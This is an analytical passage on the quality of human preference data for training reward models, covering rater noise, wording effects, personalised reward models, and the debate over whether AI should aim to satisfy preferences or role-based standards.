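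A filter meant to remove unreliable raters introduces a confound if it removes people for being lenient, because it then selects them by their views. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be stricter, and it would seem to be trained on better data.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In simulated panels of five people, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the half of annotators with lower ratios, and for 11 when they came only from the other half. The percentage could be 17 changes among about 91 prompts, or all 28 among about 150. Removing any half of the annotators will sometimes change close verdicts, so the comparison needs random halves as a baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering improves the reward model.

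### Whether better noise models are enough

Statisticians can already give each annotator their own noise level and each question its own effect. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that such models could account for the inconsistencies if there were enough annotators. They answer that a single noise scale can't distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording, and that a standard noise model handles the inconsistencies badly because they lean towards leniency.

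The second point depends on the doubtful ratio, and the problem it describes is easy to fix by adding a term to the model for how lenient each person is. The first point holds up better, because even with a richer model, researchers need repeated and reworded questions to distinguish a non-attitude from a settled but unusual opinion.

Averaging more ratings doesn't remove errors that people share. The two reactor prompts got average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30. Going from 100 people to 10,000 would reduce the standard error of each average from 3 points to 0.3, but the 15-point gap between the wordings would remain. If the two requests are equally dangerous, a reward model that learned this gap would treat one wording as safer, and people who wanted the dangerous answer could use that wording.

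Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions in a $5,000 project would cost another $250. The repeated questions would identify people who answer at random. Checking whether "helpful" means the same thing to everyone requires interviews or comparisons between groups, which cost much more.

### A reward model for each person

If people want different things, developers can train a separate reward model for each person or group. Whether this helps depends on how much people really differ and how much data each person provides. In the earlier example of the weight on a patient's child, using the average weight for everyone gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while an estimate from Maria's own eight choices gives 0.75. If Maria made enough choices to bring her error down to 0.05, it would be one fifth of the average's.

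Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried personalising reward models by group. They took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, learned a list of 16 numbers describing each person's preferences, and used the lists to sort people into two groups. Separate reward models for the two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for one shared model. All three are barely better than guessing, and they report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. A comparison with two random groups would show whether the sorting improved the predictions.

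The groups may reflect noise instead of shared preferences. Among the 16-number lists, the most similar pair singled out has a similarity of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. The 21 people form 210 pairs, and random lists of this length would produce about seven pairs at least that similar.

A personal model can also fail by learning to ignore the information it has about each user, which is known as posterior collapse. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, report that this sometimes happened with an earlier method. Their own method finds a few directions along which people's preferences vary, then asks a new user a few questions to estimate how much each direction matters to them. In a simulated driving task, for instance, people may differ in how much they value speed, keeping to the right and avoiding collisions.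 Kalra and colleagues note that predicting someone's held-out choices well doesn't guarantee behaviour that suits them, so they also trained systems on the personal rewards and tested how those systems behaved.

Sharing directions this way lets a model learn about Maria from a few answers, but it also makes the model's predictions about her depend more on her group. If everyone in the data who values caution also drives slowly, a few cautious answers from Maria will make the system drive slowly for her, whatever she thinks about speed. As with the kidney classifier, swapping the personal models among members of the same group would test whether the models had captured anything about individuals.

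Personalising can also make confounding by prompts worse. Maria may use a chatbot only at work, where she prefers short answers without sympathy. Her personal model lacks the data on how other people judge answers about grief that a model trained on everyone's choices would have. If she asks it about a death in the family, she may get the same kind of short answer without sympathy. Her preference is real and stable, but it applies only to work. A personal model is most likely to help when it is trained on many of the person's choices, on the kinds of question it will handle, and when those choices stay the same if the person is retested or the wording changes.

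### Whether preferences are the right target

Better data would not settle whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against that aim. One objection is that a ranking of options leaves out what a value means to the person. Maria may put parents first out of compassion for children or out of respect for people who keep their promises, and these reasons would guide her differently in a new case. Another objection is that some values have no common scale, so a single utility number can misrepresent someone who finds two options too different to rank. They also point out that theories of rational choice don't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a cruel preference can be as consistent as a kind one.

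They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors this way. A good doctor considers what a patient wants but doesn't prescribe whatever the patient prefers.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the objections apply to crude measurements of them. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, but he meant the preferences they would have with full information and careful reasoning, not everything they happen to choose. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about, including other people's welfare. He wants machines to remain uncertain about these preferences and keep learning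 about them. On this view, a reward model that rewards length represents people's preferences incorrectly, and that error is no argument against trying to satisfy them.

Training on preferences also has a practical defence, since people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone are hard to specify in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that even if someone chooses A over B in only 75% of contexts, training on that weak, unstable preference can be defensible, as long as the variation comes from considerations that ought to matter.

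Harsanyi's reply requires someone to decide which of Maria's actual choices to correct, because nobody can observe what she would want with full information. That decision depends on assumptions about her errors that can't be inferred from her behaviour. Russell's machine needs similar assumptions to learn. Once developers have made them, their approach is closer to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues than it first seems, because both rely on standards from outside the choice data.

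Developers who use negotiated standards still have to find out what people would agree to. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They suggest that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which they treat as equivalent, might get different levels of support. Asking for principles instead of preferences therefore doesn't avoid non-attitudes or wording effects. But people can argue about and amend a written principle, which they can't do with the weights in a reward model.

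The two approaches conflict mainly when someone prefers something the role forbids. For example, a patient may consistently prefer a chatbot that says her lump is harmless. Repeated and reworded questions could show that the preference is stable, and a reward model could learn it exactly. Russell could object that she would want the truth if she knew what was at stake, and he would usually be right. But if she did know and still preferred reassurance, he would have to count that in favour of giving it to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could say that an adviser owes her the truth, and use her preferences to decide how gently the chatbot tells her.
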